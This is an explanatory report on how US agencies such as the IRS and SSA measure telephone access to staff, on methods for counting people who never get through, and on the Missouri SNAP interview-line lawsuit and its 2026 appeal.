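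The Treasury set the IRS three targets for the 2024 filing season (January to mid-April, when most people file their tax returns). National Taxpayers Union's *On Hold* lists them as an 85% Level of Service, a wait of no more than five minutes, and an automatic callback offer for 95% of eligible callers when waits were long. The IRS reported 88%, three minutes and 97%. The Treasury announced the first two results in its *Filing Season 2024 Report Card* (2024), under a headline about "World Class Customer Service".

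According to Collins, quoted on the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, the IRS received about 39.9 million calls that season and routed about 10.3 million of them to Accounts Management employees, who answered about 9 million. The 88% is the share of those routed calls that were answered, and the 9 million answered calls were only 23% of all the calls the IRS received. Employees on other lines answered calls too. TIGTA estimates that Accounts Management handled about two-thirds of answered calls, which would put the total answered near 13.5 million, or roughly a third of the calls received.

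Employees answered 80,000 of the refund hotline's 8.3 million calls, or 1%, but its Level of Service was 77%, which implies that the calculation included only about 104,000 calls. The 1% is no better as a measure of access, because many callers presumably wanted the recorded information and got it. Neither figure shows how many calls came from people who needed an employee.

The choice of lines and months also mattered. TIGTA found that the IRS's own figure for all 60 lines with live staff was 63% in the 2024 season, and the average wait was eight minutes instead of three. Callers to the compliance lines, which handle matters such as unpaid tax, waited 19 minutes on average. Measured over the full fiscal year, the Accounts Management figure was 65% instead of 88%. It was 92% in January 2024 and 48% in June, after the staff the IRS had borrowed for the filing season had returned to other work.

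In fiscal year 2025, the IRS's Level of Service was 60%, but only 26% of callers to its Accounts Management lines spoke to an employee. Figures in the Taxpayer Advocate Service's annual report roughly account for the gap. The lines received more than 70 million calls, and employees answered about 19 million. The IRS sent about 27 million calls to voicebots, and about 11 million callers hung up before joining a queue. Without those 38 million calls, about 32 million remain, and 19 million is 59% of that.

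TIGTA recommended that the IRS publicise the figures and waiting times for all staffed lines throughout the year. The IRS disagreed, arguing that Level of Service does not show what taxpayers experience when they call, and that waiting times for more than 100 lines would confuse the public and be too much work to keep current. The first argument would also have been a reason not to publicise the 88% figure. TIGTA replied that reaching an employee is part of the experience and that managers already monitored the broader figures.

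The IRS could not drop the measure by itself, because the Treasury and the White House budget office decide which measures go into its budget documents. TIGTA answered that nothing prevented the IRS from also publishing other figures. TIGTA had recommended a "level of access" measure in 2019, but the IRS declined to develop one.

### What the telephone target cost

To meet its target of answering 85% of calls at the busiest hours, the IRS needed more people on the phones than it could use at quiet times, and it had no good way to move them to paperwork between calls. Employees spent nearly 1.3 million hours of the 2023 filing season waiting for the phone to ring. The Taxpayer Advocate Service calculates that they could have closed more than 1.5 million additional paper cases in that time, at that year's rate of 1.21 cases an hour.

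National Taxpayers Union's *Grading the IRS* cites the IRS Advisory Council's finding that employees spent some of this idle time waiting for calls to the main line, which counted towards the headline figure, while calls to specialised lines went unanswered.

Answering more calls can therefore leave taxpayers worse off. When a taxpayer calls about an amended return that has sat unread for months, the employee who answers may not be able to process it during the call, so the taxpayer may call again a few weeks later with the same problem. Collins asked the IRS to lower the target for this reason. A measure of effective access would avoid this flaw because it counts only contact with someone who can change the outcome. However, an office could still damage its other work by moving too many staff to raise that figure.

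The IRS lowered its telephone service target for 2026 to 70%. Johnson and Holtzblatt, in *Will New IRS Performance Metrics Measure Up*, link the change to staff shortages, since the agency had filled only about two-thirds of the 3,500 telephone posts it said it needed to reach 85%. The Taxpayer Advocate Service says the lower target helped the agency clear correspondence that might otherwise have waited much longer.

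### The 2026 filing season

The IRS had about 102,000 employees at the start of 2025 and about 74,000 at the end, Hussein (2026) reports in *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff*. Collins had warned that the next filing season could go badly, but the IRS processed nearly 139 million individual returns and issued more than 90 million refunds. In the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026), Collins writes that the agency did better than expected in most respects and that the vast majority of taxpayers received their refunds without significant delay. Telephone figures alone would not show this success, because about 98% of returns arrived electronically and most of the people who filed them had no reason to speak to anyone.

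But it became harder to reach an employee. IRS staff answered 9.9 million of the 48.1 million calls received, or 21%, after an average wait of 14 minutes. A year earlier, they had answered 12.4 million of 50.2 million, or 25%, after an average wait of eight minutes. Level of Service on the Accounts Management lines was 73%. Results varied widely from line to line.

| Telephone line | Calls received | Answered by staff | Average wait |
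|---|---|---|---|
| Payment plans and unpaid tax | 3.4 million | 31% | 45 minutes |
| Individual income tax | 2.7 million | 67% | 8 minutes |
| Returns frozen over suspected identity theft | 2.4 million | 19% | 20 minutes |
| Tax professionals | 1.0 million | 72% | 8 minutes |
| Questions about tax law | 598,000 | 78% | 4 minutes |

The line with the 19% answer rate is for people whose returns the IRS has suspended because it suspects that an identity thief filed them. They have to prove who they are before the agency will release their refunds. The tax professionals' line had almost four times that answer rate, so a taxpayer who could pay an accountant to call had a better chance of getting through than one who had to call the identity line. The payment and identity lines were outside Accounts Management, so their results did not affect the 73% figure.

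Refund totals also left out the long waits some taxpayers had. The IRS suspended more than 14 million returns during processing, and more than one million taxpayers got their refunds later than the agency's normal processing time, after an average wait of about 5.5 weeks. These late refunds went to only a little over 1% of the people who received refunds, too few to change the totals much. Moynihan, in *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS*, reports that paper returns took an average of 30 days to process, up from 16 the year before, and that refunds by paper check took about six weeks, up from about one. Bramwell (2026), in *Why IRS Service Problems Hit Some Taxpayers Much Harder in 2026*, also found the longer waits among people with suspended returns, paper filings or problems that needed an employee.

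Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, called the filing season "the most successful" in IRS history. Moynihan, whose project tracks the effects of the staff cuts, rejects the claim. The refund totals support Bisignano's view for people who filed electronically and had no problems, but they can't support it for someone on the frozen-refund line.

### The replacements for Level of Service

In January 2026, Bisignano announced that the IRS would replace Level of Service with the average speed of answer, the abandonment rate and the time callers spend on the line. Johnson and Holtzblatt welcomed the change but pointed out that he had not defined these figures. They asked how the agency would count callers who get an automatic response before they reach an employee. If the IRS counted these callers as answered at once, sending more calls to a bot would lower the reported average wait.

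On 26 January, Accounts Management adopted another measure, the Assistor Service Rate. "Assistor" is the IRS's word for an employee who answers taxpayers' calls. The agency describes the rate as Level of Service plus live chats, which suggests that it leaves out the same calls as Level of Service.

The IRS also plans a Customer Response Rate, which would add cases that taxpayers send on paper, such as account adjustments and identity-theft claims. The rate would be the number of calls and chats answered plus paper cases closed, divided by all the calls, chats and paper cases received in a year. The IRS calls this the "overall percentage of taxpayer inquiries resolved".

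Suppose, using invented numbers, that the IRS routes 100 calls to employees and they answer 60. The Level of Service is 60%. If the IRS also receives 50 chats and answers 45, the Assistor Service Rate is 105 out of 150, or 70%. If it also closes 90 of 100 paper cases, the Customer Response Rate is 195 out of 250, or 78%. Each new measure gives a higher figure, but callers are no more likely to get through.

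A combined rate would stop the IRS from improving its headline figure by taking staff off paper cases to wait for calls. The Taxpayer Advocate Service thinks the new rate could fully meet its request for a better measure, but only if the rate records whether the taxpayer's issue was resolved. The planned rate would count any answered call as resolved, even one that an employee ended by mistake. Closing a large backlog from earlier years would also raise the rate, even if new callers were failing to get through.

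The IRS scheduled the Customer Response Rate to begin by 1 October 2026. But according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Improve Automation and Metrics to Enhance the Taxpayer Experience*, the measure was still in development in August and awaiting approval from the agency's leaders. By then the IRS said only that it "may" begin collecting baseline figures in the 2027 fiscal year, which runs from October 2026 to September 2027.

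### The measures side by side

Effective access could stay high while the software made more mistakes or refunds slowed for everyone else, so an office needs to track it alongside the ordinary measures.

| Measure | What it divides by | Who or what it leaves out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Decisions made or checked | What happens after a wrong decision | Rises with better software while fewer people get errors corrected |
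| Average time | Completed cases | Cases still waiting, and any wait before the clock starts | Falls when many easy cases speed up and a few hard ones slow down |
| Cost per case | Completed cases | Applicants' own time and losses | Falls when an office closes its phone line |
| Satisfaction | People who answer the survey | People who never got through or were cut off | Rises when only people with easy questions get through |
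| Containment rate | Contacts with the automated system | Whether the problem was solved | Rises when people give up |
| First Touch Resolution | Recorded calls and visits | People who never made contact | Counts a person who gives up after one call as a success |
| Level of Service | Calls routed to staff on the main lines | Other lines, automated responses and early hang-ups | Rises when the system sends more calls to a bot |
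| Customer Response Rate (planned) | Calls, chats and paper cases received | Whether an answered call solved anything | Rises when paper closures offset unanswered calls |
| Share of all calls answered by staff | All calls received | People who never call | Falls when people ring repeatedly, or when more callers want only a recording |
| Effective access | People in need | People who don't need a human | Stays high while the software makes more mistakes, if those affected can still reach someone |

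## How can people who never got through be counted?

No office keeps a list of the people in need. Call logs record calls, and case systems record applications and reviews, but neither records someone who read a refusal letter and did nothing. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) points out that records of how much people use a public service reflect both demand and access. A low number of review requests could therefore mean that few people need a review or that few of those who need one manage to ask.

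Accurate phone records can still leave out people who never got through. The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays American pensions and disability benefits. Its internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, recalculated the agency's published telephone figures and found them correct (*Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics*, 2025). But of about 94 million calls to the national line in the 2025 fiscal year, about 25 million ended without any service, and the average waiting times exclude them. Some of the 25 million were callbacks that staff had not made by the end of the day, which the SSA cancels. The agency had no count of dropped calls. In the SSA's survey, 87% of respondents said the first contact had resolved their issue, but only callers who had spoken to an employee could take part.

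### Test calls

Outsiders can learn what happens to callers by placing test calls. In June 2025, staff of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who doubted the Social Security Administration's published waiting times, called its national line every hour on six working days. They published the full log of 51 calls (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2025). Agency employees answered 19, after an average wait of 102 minutes. The line dropped 23, and Warren's staff gave up on the other nine.

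In the log, SSA employees answered all six 9 a.m. calls, after waits of about an hour, and none of the 22 calls that began at 2 p.m. or later. Someone who could call only after a morning shift would not have got through on any of the six days.

The SSA's own average for that month was 13.3 minutes. Much of the gap comes from callbacks, because the SSA records a wait of zero for anyone who accepts its first offer to ring back. Callers who stayed on hold waited an average of 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). That is still well below Warren's 102 minutes, which comes from only 19 answered calls over six days. The answer rate of 19 in 51, or 37%, is also uncertain. Its margin of error is about 13 points either way, and calls on the same day are not fully independent because they meet the same queue.

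The result also goes out of date quickly. By September 2025 the average time on hold had fallen to 19 minutes, after the SSA began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the phones. Frank Bisignano, who runs both the SSA and the IRS, told lawmakers in June 2026 that phone waits had fallen by 75%, according to Associated Press' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026). Critics replied that temporarily moving staff had shifted the bottlenecks elsewhere. A second round of hourly calls would show whether people who call in the afternoon now get through.

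Test calls take the most time when a service is hardest to reach. Warren's 51 calls took 59 hours, nearly all of it on hold. An estimate accurate to within five percentage points would have taken about 360 calls and, at the same waits, more than 400 hours.

Warren's staff tested only whether anyone picked up, but the IRS once tested the answers too. Rosage's *The Evolution of IRS Telephone Quality Measures* describes a programme that began in 1988, in which trained reviewers rang the tax-law line posing as taxpayers and scored the replies. Over 11 weeks in 1989, eight test callers completed 14,876 calls using 62 agreed questions, and employees answered 62.8% correctly. GAO (1990), the audit agency of the US Congress, listened in on 577 of the calls, scored them itself and judged the result reliable.

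The IRS programme could test only general questions about tax law, because employees need a caller's identity and tax records to answer most questions about the caller's own account, and an invented taxpayer has neither. Any test caller would face a similar limit. For example, one with an invented rent refusal could find out whether a housing office answers its phone, but not whether the person who answers would look at payslips and reverse the decision. An auditor could instead ask real claimants to keep a diary of their calls, although people who agree to do so are probably more persistent than most.

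The programme could also be gamed. Employees learned to recognise the test callers, even though the IRS changed the questions from time to time. About two weeks into the 1989 test, the IRS added a category of "right" answers that fell short of the standard it had agreed with GAO, and reported a higher accuracy rate that included them. GAO objected, and the IRS agreed to drop the looser scoring the following year. Test callers sometimes failed to get through, which was one reason GAO could not monitor every call it had sampled. A programme that scores only completed calls misses people who never get through, just as an ordinary call log does. In 1997 the IRS began to replace test calls with reviewers who listened to real calls.

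### Linking calls to cases

A long call log may come from a few people calling repeatedly or from many people, so the number of calls doesn't show how many people tried to get through. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026), a study of a food-aid call centre, explains that applicants who hang up tend to ring again because they have nowhere else to go. Their repeat calls lengthen the queue, which leads more callers to hang up.

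An office can count people who never got through by linking its call records to its case files. It should start with everyone refused in a given month, because a list of callers leaves out anyone who never rang. For each refused applicant, an analyst gathers every call, chat, visit and review request with the same case number. The analyst then records when the person first spoke to anyone, when they first reached a human authorised to change the decision, when the payment stopped or the appeal period ended, and whether the decision changed.

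In the invented benefits office, linking would show that 300 people made the 1,000 calls and that 150 of them spoke to someone in the 240 answered calls. It would also identify the refused applicants who had made no contact. The office still would not know why they had stayed away, or which of them it had refused wrongly.

Calls can't be linked to a case if they end before the caller gives a case number. Anderson (2024), in *County Public Benefits Phone Systems in California*, found that some county phone systems ask callers for details such as a Social Security number or date of birth, and disconnect them if the software finds no match. The counties' call-centre software did not count dropped calls, and it kept no official record of calls it disconnected because the queue was full. A woman whom the system cut off nine times would appear in the linked file as someone who never called.

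Matching by telephone number recovers some of these calls if the system kept the number. Anderson lists the rate of repeat calls from one number as a standard measure, which can indicate problems that the first call did not solve. But relatives share phones and people with little money may change numbers often, so this method will sometimes count two people as one or one person as two.

Linked records are also a privacy risk. They could include a person's income, household, disabilities and every request for help. In February 2024, hackers used stolen passwords to get into thousands of accounts in California's online benefits system. An office might also misuse the records, for example by treating frequent calls as a sign of fraud, and applicants who feared this might stop calling.

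To share caller data more safely, New York's parks department gave researchers a code in place of each caller's identity. The researchers could still remove repeat reports by the same person, but the department did not allow them to pass the data on. A benefits office could similarly have a separate team link the records, replace names and case numbers with random codes, destroy the key once the analysis was finished, and publish only totals for groups large enough that no one could be identified.

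Staff write the entries behind a linked figure, so they can improve it without helping anyone. They might log a voicemail as a conversation. An auditor can check the entries by phoning a sample of the people whose files show that they reached a human.

### Asking refused applicants

A survey can include people who never called if interviewers sample from the list of refusals. They can ask how far each person got toward reaching someone who could change the decision. Respondents often cannot tell whether their refusal was wrong, so someone also has to re-decide the sampled cases, including those nobody appealed.

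The standard formula gives the number of people needed. For an expected access rate p and a margin of error e, at 95% confidence, the sample size is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

If p is 20% and e is five points, the office needs to survey 3.84 × 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 0.0025, or about 246 people. If the survey finds 20%, the office can report a range of 15% to 25%. Ranges calculated this way contain the true figure in about 95 of every 100 surveys. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take four times as many people, or 984.

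Each group that the office reports separately needs its own sample of 246 people who needed an authorised human, so five language groups would take 1,230 people. If only one refused applicant in four turned out to be in need, the office would have to re-decide about 4,900 refusals to find them. It could save money by re-deciding the cases first and interviewing only the people in need. At half an hour each, 1,230 interviews would take 615 hours, not counting the time spent finding people.

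Even then, small differences between groups would be uncertain. If two groups of 246 had access rates of 20% and 15%, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly seven points, so the gap could be due to chance. In 1990, the IRS Commissioner wanted GAO to delete a table of accuracy rates for each call site because the samples were too small to be meaningful. GAO kept the table, whose margins ran from about five to just over six points, and added the range for each site. An office whose worst-served group is small could likewise publish that group's rate with its range.

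A larger sample does not correct for people who never respond. Suppose interviewers approach 400 people in need and 240 reply, of whom 60, or 25%, reached an authorised human in time. If only 16 of the 160 who did not reply also got through, the true figure for all 400 is 19%. From the replies alone, the true figure could be anywhere from 15%, if no one else got through, to 55%, if everyone else did. The people who did not reply may well include those who lost a home or a phone after the refusal, who are the most important to count. Linked records can narrow the range, because a case file may show what happened to people the interviewers could not find.

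The result also depends on who runs the survey. An office surveying its own cases could leave out those it had marked as withdrawn, or interview people a week after the refusal, before many of them had given up. An independent body should draw the sample and set the questions and interview date in advance.

People who abandon an online form don't appear in any list of refusals. A survey of the whole population can find them, and the UN's access to justice indicator uses this method for disputes of every kind. The survey has to be large, because most people interviewed will not have had the problem. If one adult in 100 had needed an authorised human in the past two years, interviewers would have to speak to about 24,600 adults to find 246. A government could reduce the cost by adding a few questions to a survey it already runs, but the answers would describe the whole country and not any particular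 office.

### Estimating what goes unreported

Cities have a similar problem with potholes and fallen trees, because they learn of most of them only when somebody complains. New York residents report them through a service called 311. If one neighbourhood sends fewer reports, it may have fewer problems, or its residents may be less likely to report them.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, use duplicate reports of the same problem to separate how often problems occur from how often residents report them. The first report shows that a fallen branch exists. They then count any further reports until an inspector deals with the branch or a fixed period ends. They leave out the first report because every branch in the data has at least one. Dividing the number of further reports by the days of observation gives the rate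 at which residents report a branch once it has fallen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the city observes fallen branches for a total of 100 days in each of two neighbourhoods. Residents of the first send 50 further reports, a rate of 0.5 a day, so the first report of a new branch there takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.5, or two days. Residents of the second send 25, so the first report takes an average of four days. If volunteers clear every branch after three days, the share never reported is e^(−0.5×3), or 22%, in the first neighbourhood and e^(−0.25×3), or 47%, in the second. With 100 fallen branches in each, the city would hear about 78 in the first and 53 in the second. In practice many incidents attracted no further reports, so the researchers added a term for them to their model.

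The method revealed large differences in how quickly New Yorkers reported problems. Residents took an estimated 2.2 days to report a typical hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root damage to pavements or sewers, the estimates were 111 and 221 days. Some neighbourhoods reported the same kind of problem three times as fast as others, and reporting was faster where incomes were higher, more residents had degrees and more residents were white. Data from Chicago also showed large differences between neighbourhoods, though some demographic patterns differed. The researchers checked their estimates using storms, because they knew roughly when those trees had come down.

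The method cannot be applied unchanged to a benefits office, because it needs several people to come across the same problem and report it independently. Liu and colleagues warn that it does not easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in a flat, and a refusal letter is also private. If the cleaner rings ten times, her calls show how determined she is, but not how many people in her position never rang.

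Other researchers have compared complaints with inspections that the city carries out anyway. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 9.6 million New York complaints with about a million inspection ratings for things such as streets, parks and rats, leaving out inspections that complaints had probably triggered. Where conditions were equally bad, neighbourhoods with higher incomes complained more. Predictions based on both complaints and inspections matched the real ratings far better than predictions based on complaints alone.

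This approach does suit a benefits office, where re-deciding a random sample of refusals serves as the unprompted inspection. Suppose the office finds the same error rate in two districts, but one sends in half as many requests for review. The shortfall is an estimate of how many people there did not know about reviews, did not try or could not get through. It does not identify those people or show which reason applies.

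Without such a correction, an office may send its reviewers where people already complain most. *Scaling the Queue* (Aldridge, Donat and colleagues, 2026), a study of software for sorting New York's building complaints, warns that a system trained on raw complaint records will inherit their gaps and may widen them. Liu and colleagues' method works only if staff log duplicate reports and let researchers see them, so an agency that doesn't do both could make its under-reporting impossible to measure.

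### Published scorecards

The methods so far need a special study, whereas a scorecard uses figures that agencies could publish every month. Some of these figures cover people who drop out before a call log could record them. Besides its call-centre measures, Code for America's *The National Safety Net Scorecard* includes the share of website visitors who begin an application but cannot create an account or prove their identity online. It also includes the share of notices that come back undelivered and the share of applications that people finish, broken down by language.

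The scorecard's participation rate compares the number of people who receive a benefit with an estimate of how many are eligible. In 2020, 66% of eligible Californians received food aid, compared with a national average of 78%, according to federal figures that Anderson cites. The rate takes into account eligible people who never applied, but it does not distinguish people who did not want the benefit from those who could not get through the process.

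Churn is the share of households that lose a benefit at renewal and apply again within 30, 60 or 90 days. Many of them were probably still eligible but could not sort out a problem before the payments stopped. Churn is cheap to measure because it needs only case records, but households that give up for good lower the figure.

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a Washington research institute, designed the scorecard with Code for America. Its *What We Measure Matters* proposes a shorter list of measures for food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. States would report each month how quickly they process cases, how many cases are overdue, how many procedural denials they issue, how many Medicaid renewals need no action from the enrollee, how many calls they receive and answer, and how long callers wait. Where possible, they would break the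 figures down by language, gender, race and disability. CBPP accepts that this is hard, because states record these details inconsistently and some applicants do not trust the questions. Congress required states to report Medicaid call volumes, waiting times and abandoned calls, but only from April 2023 to June 2024. Daw and colleagues note that routine federal checks on food aid sample case files for payment errors and do not look for eligible households that never finished applying.

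None of these lists would give the share of people in need who reached an authorised human in time. They can show where to look, and a few interviews sometimes explain a figure better than more data would. Anderson interviewed food-aid recipients, staff of the system that California's counties share and people at organisations that help applicants. Every worker from those organisations named waiting times as a barrier. One recipient, Valerie, had her benefits wrongly cancelled repeatedly, and got them back only after a colleague at the state senate suggested contacting her county supervisor's office. Anderson acknowledges that the interviews included no non-English speakers, disabled people or undocumented residents, who may find the phone systems hardest to use.

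Publishing figures gives an agency a reason to improve them by any available means, a danger that Daw and colleagues raise about their own measures. The agency may also change which figures it publishes. In March 2025 the SSA added 13 telephone measures to its website, including average hold time and average callback wait. In April it kept only three of the 13, though it added some new charts and live figures. By July the site showed only the average speed of answer, calls handled by automation, total customers served and the share of calls answered within set times. The SSA had five commissioners or acting commissioners that year, and its staff told the auditors that the choice of measures reflected what each commissioner thought most important to the public. Such changes would be easier to see if a rule fixed the list in advance and required an agency to keep publishing an old measure for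 a year or two alongside any replacement.

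## What did the Missouri food-aid case show about access by telephone?

Missouri could not drop telephone measures as the SSA's leaders could when they preferred others, because a federal judge had fixed the list. From June 2024 the state had to send him monthly figures on its food-aid call centre and disclose any change in how it defined or collected them. A year later he also set targets.

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) gives low-income American households money for food each month. The federal government pays for it, and the Department of Social Services runs it in Missouri. Applicants have to complete an interview, and recipients usually have another when they renew. Federal rules normally require the agency to schedule the interview, but Missouri had a waiver and instead sent applicants a letter telling them to ring the call centre within five days. If they had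 not completed the interview 30 days after applying, the department's software refused the application, even if they had rung every day.

Effective access is unusually easy to define in this case. Nearly every applicant needed to reach an authorised human, since the staff who held interviews could also process cases. The department's case system marked the applications that required an interview, and the harm came on day 30. The share of marked applicants who completed an interview by then, excluding anyone who no longer wanted the benefit, would be close to effective access. The figures the judge ordered did not include this share.

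### Three applicants

In *Holmes v. Knodell* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri described the plaintiffs' attempts to get food aid call by call. Mary Holmes had throat cancer, a chronic lung disease, no internet connection and no reliable transport. In the first week of January 2022 she called three times to ask for an application form but did not get through. On 10 January she paid a relative to drive her to a local office, where she handed in the form and asked for an interview. Staff told her to expect a call. She answered when it came two days later, but the system never connected her to anyone.

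The next day she joined the queue behind 472 people and waited two hours. The day after that, 692 people were ahead of her, and she waited 97 minutes. On several other attempts the system deflected her calls. In the week of 7 February the department refused her application because she had not completed an interview. She sued later that month, and the department approved her benefits on 20 March 2023, more than 14 months after she applied.

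Denise Davis applied online in November 2022, but the department never registered the application because, it says, the Social Security number was wrong. She applied again in December and called several times a week. More than once she held for two or three hours, until fewer than 100 people were ahead of her, and then a recording told her to try later and the system cut her off. The department refused that application too. After she applied a third time, a worker finally answered, took her Social Security number and hung up. The call lasted 5 minutes 52 seconds, and an answer rate would count it as a success.

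Andrew Dallas, who has epilepsy, wrote on a department form in December 2021 that he could not understand the paperwork and asked for help. He got no help when his renewal papers arrived in January 2023, so he called about ten times in three days. On at least three of those calls, he did not get past the language menu. He never lost his benefits, so a count of refusals would not include him, even though he needed a person and could not reach one.

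All three got their interviews after joining the lawsuit. At the judge's suggestion, the lawyers also began giving the department the names of other applicants who could not get through, just over three dozen in all, and the department promptly scheduled their interviews. As with Elliott's letter to PayPal, this helped only people who had found someone to speak for them.

### How the call centre turned people away

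Callers to the interview line joined the queue if it held fewer people than a limit set by the department. Otherwise, the telephone software estimated the wait and added two hours. If the total ran past the 6 p.m. closing time, the software played a recording and ended the call. With an estimated wait of two hours, that rule turns away everyone who calls after 2 p.m. In the first half of 2023, the line routinely began turning callers away by about that time.

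In early 2023 the department replaced the recording that told callers to try again later with one that listed alternatives, including the website, the local offices and an online chat. It also began labelling these calls "redirected" instead of "deflected", but the callers still did not get an interview. Davis tried the chat twice, and both times it sent her back to the call centre. Anyone who followed only the figure for "deflected" calls would have wrongly concluded that the problem had gone away.

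The department also called applicants, usually once, the day after it registered the application. Those who answered could press 1 if they had 20 to 30 minutes free, but they might still be put on hold. If they pressed 2 because they did not have time, the system never called about that application again, which made it harder for people who answered at work.

Applicants could book an appointment by phone, but only after their call had reached the queue. The whole state had 15 telephone slots an hour, at most 180 a day, and people with other kinds of business could take them too. The automatic dialler's daily list usually held 1,300 to 2,500 calls. The booking system did not account for the 30-day deadline. Of the 123 local offices, 19 had one staff member and 60 had two.

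### The March 2025 figures

Judge Douglas Harpool ruled against the department on 9 May 2024. Settlement talks then failed, and in *Holmes v. Bax* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri published the latest monthly figures. (The case took the name of the department's new director.)

| March 2025 | General line | Interview line |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 1 h 2 min 13 s | 49 min 37 s |
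| Longest wait | 4 h 46 min 25 s | 6 h 3 min 55 s |
| Deflected calls | 15,990 | 50,488 |
| Calls in which the caller hung up | 12,799 | 15,896 |
| Average wait before hanging up | 28 min 36 s | 37 min 11 s |

Judge Harpool saw no progress since 2023. The interview line's average wait had not improved from July 2023, when it was a little over 50 minutes, but its deflections had fallen by about a fifth from 64,053. The figures don't show how many people got through or how many the deflections affected. Harpool had not asked for the number of answered calls, so nobody could calculate an answer rate from the reports.

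The best-known figure from the case, 48.22%, is probably the share of SNAP denials that were due to missed interviews. Harpool described it as a share of applications, writing that the department had rejected "a shocking 48.22% of SNAP applications" solely because the applicant had not completed an interview. The National Center for Law and Economic Justice, whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs, does the same in *Federal court orders Missouri to take action to improve SNAP*. But the 2025 figure comes from monthly reports that Harpool ordered in 2024, which had to include "the percentage of denials" due to missed interviews. His 2024 ruling used both wordings for 2023, with half of "applications" on one page and over half of "all denials" in July on another. Daw and colleagues also use both.

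Suppose 1,000 people apply, the department refuses 400, and 193 of those refusals are for missed interviews. That is 48% of denials but only 19% of applications. If the 48% were a share of applications, 482 people would have lost their applications this way. The conversion needs only the overall refusal rate:

share of applications = share of denials × refusal rate

How far Missouri was from the judge's target depends on whether 48.22% is a share of denials or of all applications. His 2025 order limited refusals for missed interviews to 20% of all applications. If 48.22% is a share of denials, the state would already have met that limit in any month when it refused fewer than about 41% of applicants. If it is a share of applications, the state would have had to cut these refusals by more than half. The figure can be compared with Los Angeles's procedural denial rate, which was about 30% before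 an experiment with flexible interviews, only if both rates use the same denominator.

With either denominator, the rate includes some people who were ineligible or had changed their minds. It leaves out anyone who, like Holmes in her first week, could not get a form. Because it counts applications, one woman who applied three times and missed three interviews adds three refusals.

### The targets

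On 6 May 2025 Harpool ordered the department to do whatever was necessary to meet two benchmarks. Ninety per cent of callers on both lines were to wait no more than 20 minutes, and the department was to refuse no more than 20% of all applications because of missed interviews. The waiting-time benchmark was much looser than the private-sector goal the department had cited of answering 80% of calls within two minutes.

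The order also barred the department from refusing an application for a missed interview if the applicant had made "reasonable attempts" to complete one. Any of the following was enough:

- The applicant had called the interview line more than once and been deflected.
- The applicant had joined the queue on two occasions and held for more than 15 minutes each time.
- The applicant had visited a local office after applying, and staff had logged the visit.
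- The applicant had booked an interview, by phone or in person.

The first condition would have kept both Holmes's and Davis's applications open. The department could check whether it was met, because the interview line asks for a case number, or a Social Security number and date of birth, before callers reach the queue. The condition would not protect someone whose calls ended at the language menu, as some of Dallas's did, or someone who waited on hold for three hours on her one free day.

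Each part of the order made up for a weakness in another. The department could have met the 20-minute benchmark by admitting fewer callers to the queue, since the order did not say whether a deflected caller counted as a caller. But more deflections would have meant more applications that it could not refuse. Even with the ban on refusals, an application could stay open for months without an interview while the applicant got no food aid, so the department would also have had to report the number and age of open applications.

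The court set 26 other requirements along with the benchmarks. The department had to offer appointments to deflected callers and to anyone on hold for more than 20 minutes, text applicants before calling them, and calculate every quarter how many call-centre staff it needed. If it met the benchmarks for more than 12 consecutive months, it could ask the court to end its supervision. Harpool set no penalty for missing the benchmarks, but he would consider more specific changes if he saw no substantial progress within six months.

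The department objected that the plaintiffs' proposals, many of which became part of the order, would amount to micromanagement by the court. It also said it lacked the money. Harpool was not persuaded, partly because the federal government paid half of the administrative costs.

### The appeal

The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which includes Missouri, decided *Holmes v. Bax* on 19 August 2026 in an opinion written by Shepherd (2026). The court upheld the finding that the department had violated Holmes's and Davis's constitutional rights, reversed the findings under the SNAP Act and vacated the injunction, including the benchmarks.

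The SNAP Act requires states to provide "timely, accurate, and fair service" to applicants. The plaintiffs sued under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue state officials for violating their rights. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that a statute supports such a suit only if it clearly and unambiguously creates individual rights. The appeals court found that the passages the plaintiffs relied on impose duties on agencies but do not give applicants individual rights. When a state fails to meet those duties, the usual remedy is for the federal government to withhold the state's funds.

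The constitutional claim did not depend on the SNAP Act creating such a right, because the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law, and both sides agreed that SNAP benefits count as property. To decide how much process a state owes, courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the cost to the government of a better one. Holmes and Davis stood to lose food. Missouri argued that they could have asked for a hearing after the refusal, but the court held that a later hearing is inadequate when the benefit pays for essential food. It considered the cost of giving applicants real access to the interview comparatively modest.

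Holmes and Davis asked for "meaningful access" to the interview that Missouri already required, not for a new procedure, and the court agreed that due process entitled them to it. On this point the court relied on what had happened to the two of them, call by call, and did not use the call centre's statistics. It did not set a maximum wait or deflection rate. One judge, James Loken, agreed with the result on due process but did not join the reasoning.

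Dallas won his claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act because he had asked the department for help and it had not provided any, but Holmes lost hers because she had never requested an adjustment. The court also dismissed Empower Missouri, the anti-poverty organisation that had sued alongside them. Empower Missouri had spent $96,000 responding to the department's failures, but spending money to oppose a policy does not by itself give an organisation the right to sue.

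The appeals court vacated the injunction for two reasons. Harpool had not considered whether the plaintiffs had an adequate remedy at law, which usually means money, and a court may issue an injunction only if they do not. He had also ordered changes for every SNAP applicant in Missouri when only three people still had valid claims. He must now decide whether Holmes and Davis, who have due process claims, and Dallas, who has a disability discrimination claim, have an adequate remedy at law. If they do not, any new injunction must be no broader than those three need.

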